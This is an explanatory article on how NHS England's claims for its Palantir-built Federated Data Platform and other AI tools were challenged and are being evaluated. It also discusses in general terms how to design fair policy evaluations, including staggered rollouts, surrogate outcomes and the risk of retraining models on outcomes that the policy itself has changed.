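On 6 June 2026, NHS England added a sentence to its methods page saying that it could not "draw conclusions about cause and effect". Three days later, the minister Preet Kaur Gill, answering for the Department of Health and Social Care, told Parliament that the platform was "delivering for the NHS" and repeated the claim of more than 100,000 additional patients.

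The Week reported that the Office for Statistics Regulation had found NHS England lacked sufficient evidence that the platform was directly responsible for improvements. The regulator's statement of 22 July, *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, is milder. It concerns how NHS England presented its figures, not whether the platform works. The regulator welcomed the new sentence and said it had received assurances that NHS England's chief statistician was independent. It also concluded that statisticians should have a stronger role in what NHS England and the health department tell the public, and said it expected ministers to cite the figures clearly and accurately.

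NHS England agreed to put the warning on its main results page, prepare a schedule for publishing results by trust, and make clear that hospitals write their own case studies. It also said it would consider using comparison groups, but pointed out that trusts had adopted the platform on different dates. A phased introduction relies on different dates to make comparisons, but well-run hospitals may have been readier to join early, which would bias the results. A lottery among willing trusts to decide the order of joining could have prevented that bias.

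In August, *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to* (Koopman, 2026) reported that, according to NHS data, the discharge tool had reduced delays by as much as 28 percent. A maximum is a poor guide to the average hospital's results. According to UA.News' *29 NHS trusts have not launched or do not use Palantir system*, NHS England had counted 117,539 additional operations by November but acknowledged that it could not prove the platform had caused them.

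NHS England had also published a list of 137 trusts it said were benefiting from the platform. *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed the Guardian's finding that 29 of them said they did not use it. NHS England explained that some trusts used it for internal analysis and reporting instead of patient care. Ten days later, *NHS England reportedly deletes misleading Palantir benefits list* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the list's reported removal. An evaluation that counted those 29 trusts as users would have underestimated any benefit at the hospitals that used the tools.

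NHS England has made similar claims about other AI. It announced that AI triage had cut the number of people queuing on the phone at a Sussex general practice by 29 percent. Trust the Evidence's *Statistics, claims and AI* quotes NHS England's press office as saying that the figure compared five months at the practice with the same months a year earlier. Results from one practice, with no other practice for comparison, are a very weak basis for expecting the same result across the country.

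### The audit and evaluation still to come

The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, is studying whether the NHS is on track to get the improvements it expects from joining up patient data. The study, described in the office's *Integrating patient records*, is broader than the platform and is expected this winter, according to The Week. None of the ten reports that the office published from 21 October to 2 December 2026 was about the platform. However, an MP told the April 2026 debate that, according to the audit office and the supplier, the contract had partly delivered three or four of its 13 core capabilities (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

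NHS England has commissioned an independent evaluation from a team at Imperial College London. The team's draft plan, *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026), starts with the theatre-scheduling tool and OPTICA. The main method is an *interrupted time series*, in which the team projects a trust's earlier trend forward and checks whether results departed from it after the tool was introduced. This would avoid crediting OPTICA with an improvement that was already under way. Where the data allow, the team will also compare trusts that use the tool with similar trusts that do not.

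The team will set out its outcomes and methods in a written plan before it analyses results, and it will deliberately include hospitals where introduction was slow. It considers random allocation neither feasible nor appropriate. Random allocation would also have come too late for most trusts, since 139 were already live by the end of May 2026. The team accepts that its methods cannot establish cause with certainty.

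The final report is due in April 2029, one month after the extended contract ends. The government plans to choose the next supplier before then, so ministers will need interim results if the evaluation is to affect that choice.

### Slow results and altered data

When a policy takes years to affect deaths, as breast cancer screening does, a ministry could look at earlier signs, but some are misleading. Screening almost always finds more early cancers, including some that would never have caused harm. A fall in the number of advanced cancers is better evidence, because it suggests that doctors are catching dangerous tumours sooner. By the time the deaths are known, the supplier may have replaced the AI system many times, and the saved prediction will be the only record of what the original version forecast.

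A policy can also change the data that a ministry later uses to judge it. Some of the NHS platform's tools help staff remove people from waiting lists, such as those who have died or already had treatment. NHS England counts 993,477 removals through one such tool but has no record of how many removals staff made before the tool existed. Correcting a list is useful, but a shorter list doesn't mean that the remaining patients are treated sooner.

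A successful policy can make a good model look wrong. Suppose a system predicts 100 deaths among 10,000 people at high risk, the ministry protects them, and 50 die. If the supplier retrains the system on those results without recording who received protection, the system will estimate these people's risk at half its true level. It may then drop some of them from the list, and their deaths will rise again. To avoid this, the data have to show who received protection and when. Outcomes that the policy cannot easily alter, such as deaths from all causes, are also safer to use than counts of diagnoses.

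### Is it fair to make some districts wait?

If the policy works, people in the districts that wait will suffer harm it could have prevented. Using the earlier figures, a year's delay for 500,000 people would lead to about 100 extra admissions. The case for a lottery is strongest when the ministry doesn't have enough doses or trained staff for everyone, because some districts would have to wait anyway. It is weaker when one district is clearly in greater danger. The ministry could then start there and draw lots among the rest.

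The size of the waiting group depends on which mistake would be worse. In a country of 10 million, the ministry could start with 500,000 people and make 9.5 million wait, or start almost everywhere and make only 500,000 wait:

| Extra admissions in one year | Start with 500,000 | Start with 9.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Policy cuts admissions by 10% | 1,900 from delay | 100 from delay |
| Policy raises admissions by 10% | 100 from the policy | 1,900 from the policy |

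Starting with a small group of residents makes sense when a policy is untried and might do harm. If the policy very probably works but the size of its benefit is uncertain, it makes more sense to start with most residents and have only a small group wait. Either way, residents should be able to find out that they are part of a test, how the ministry chose the order, and when the policy will reach them.

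### Why ministers rarely reverse a policy

A minister who ends a policy admits that it failed, and the people who benefited from it will object. In November 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force stopped recommending routine mammograms for all women in their forties. Congress responded by requiring insurers, in the 2010 health law, to disregard that recommendation. Lawmakers may have had good reasons to keep the coverage, but their response shows how hard it is to withdraw screening that people have come to expect.

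Reversing a policy is somewhat easier when the minister can point to a threshold rule that everyone accepted before the results were known. The rule could also end the policy automatically in the first districts unless the minister publishes reasons for continuing. The minister can still give weak reasons, but the state auditor, who has kept the original prediction, can publish it next to the result on the same day.
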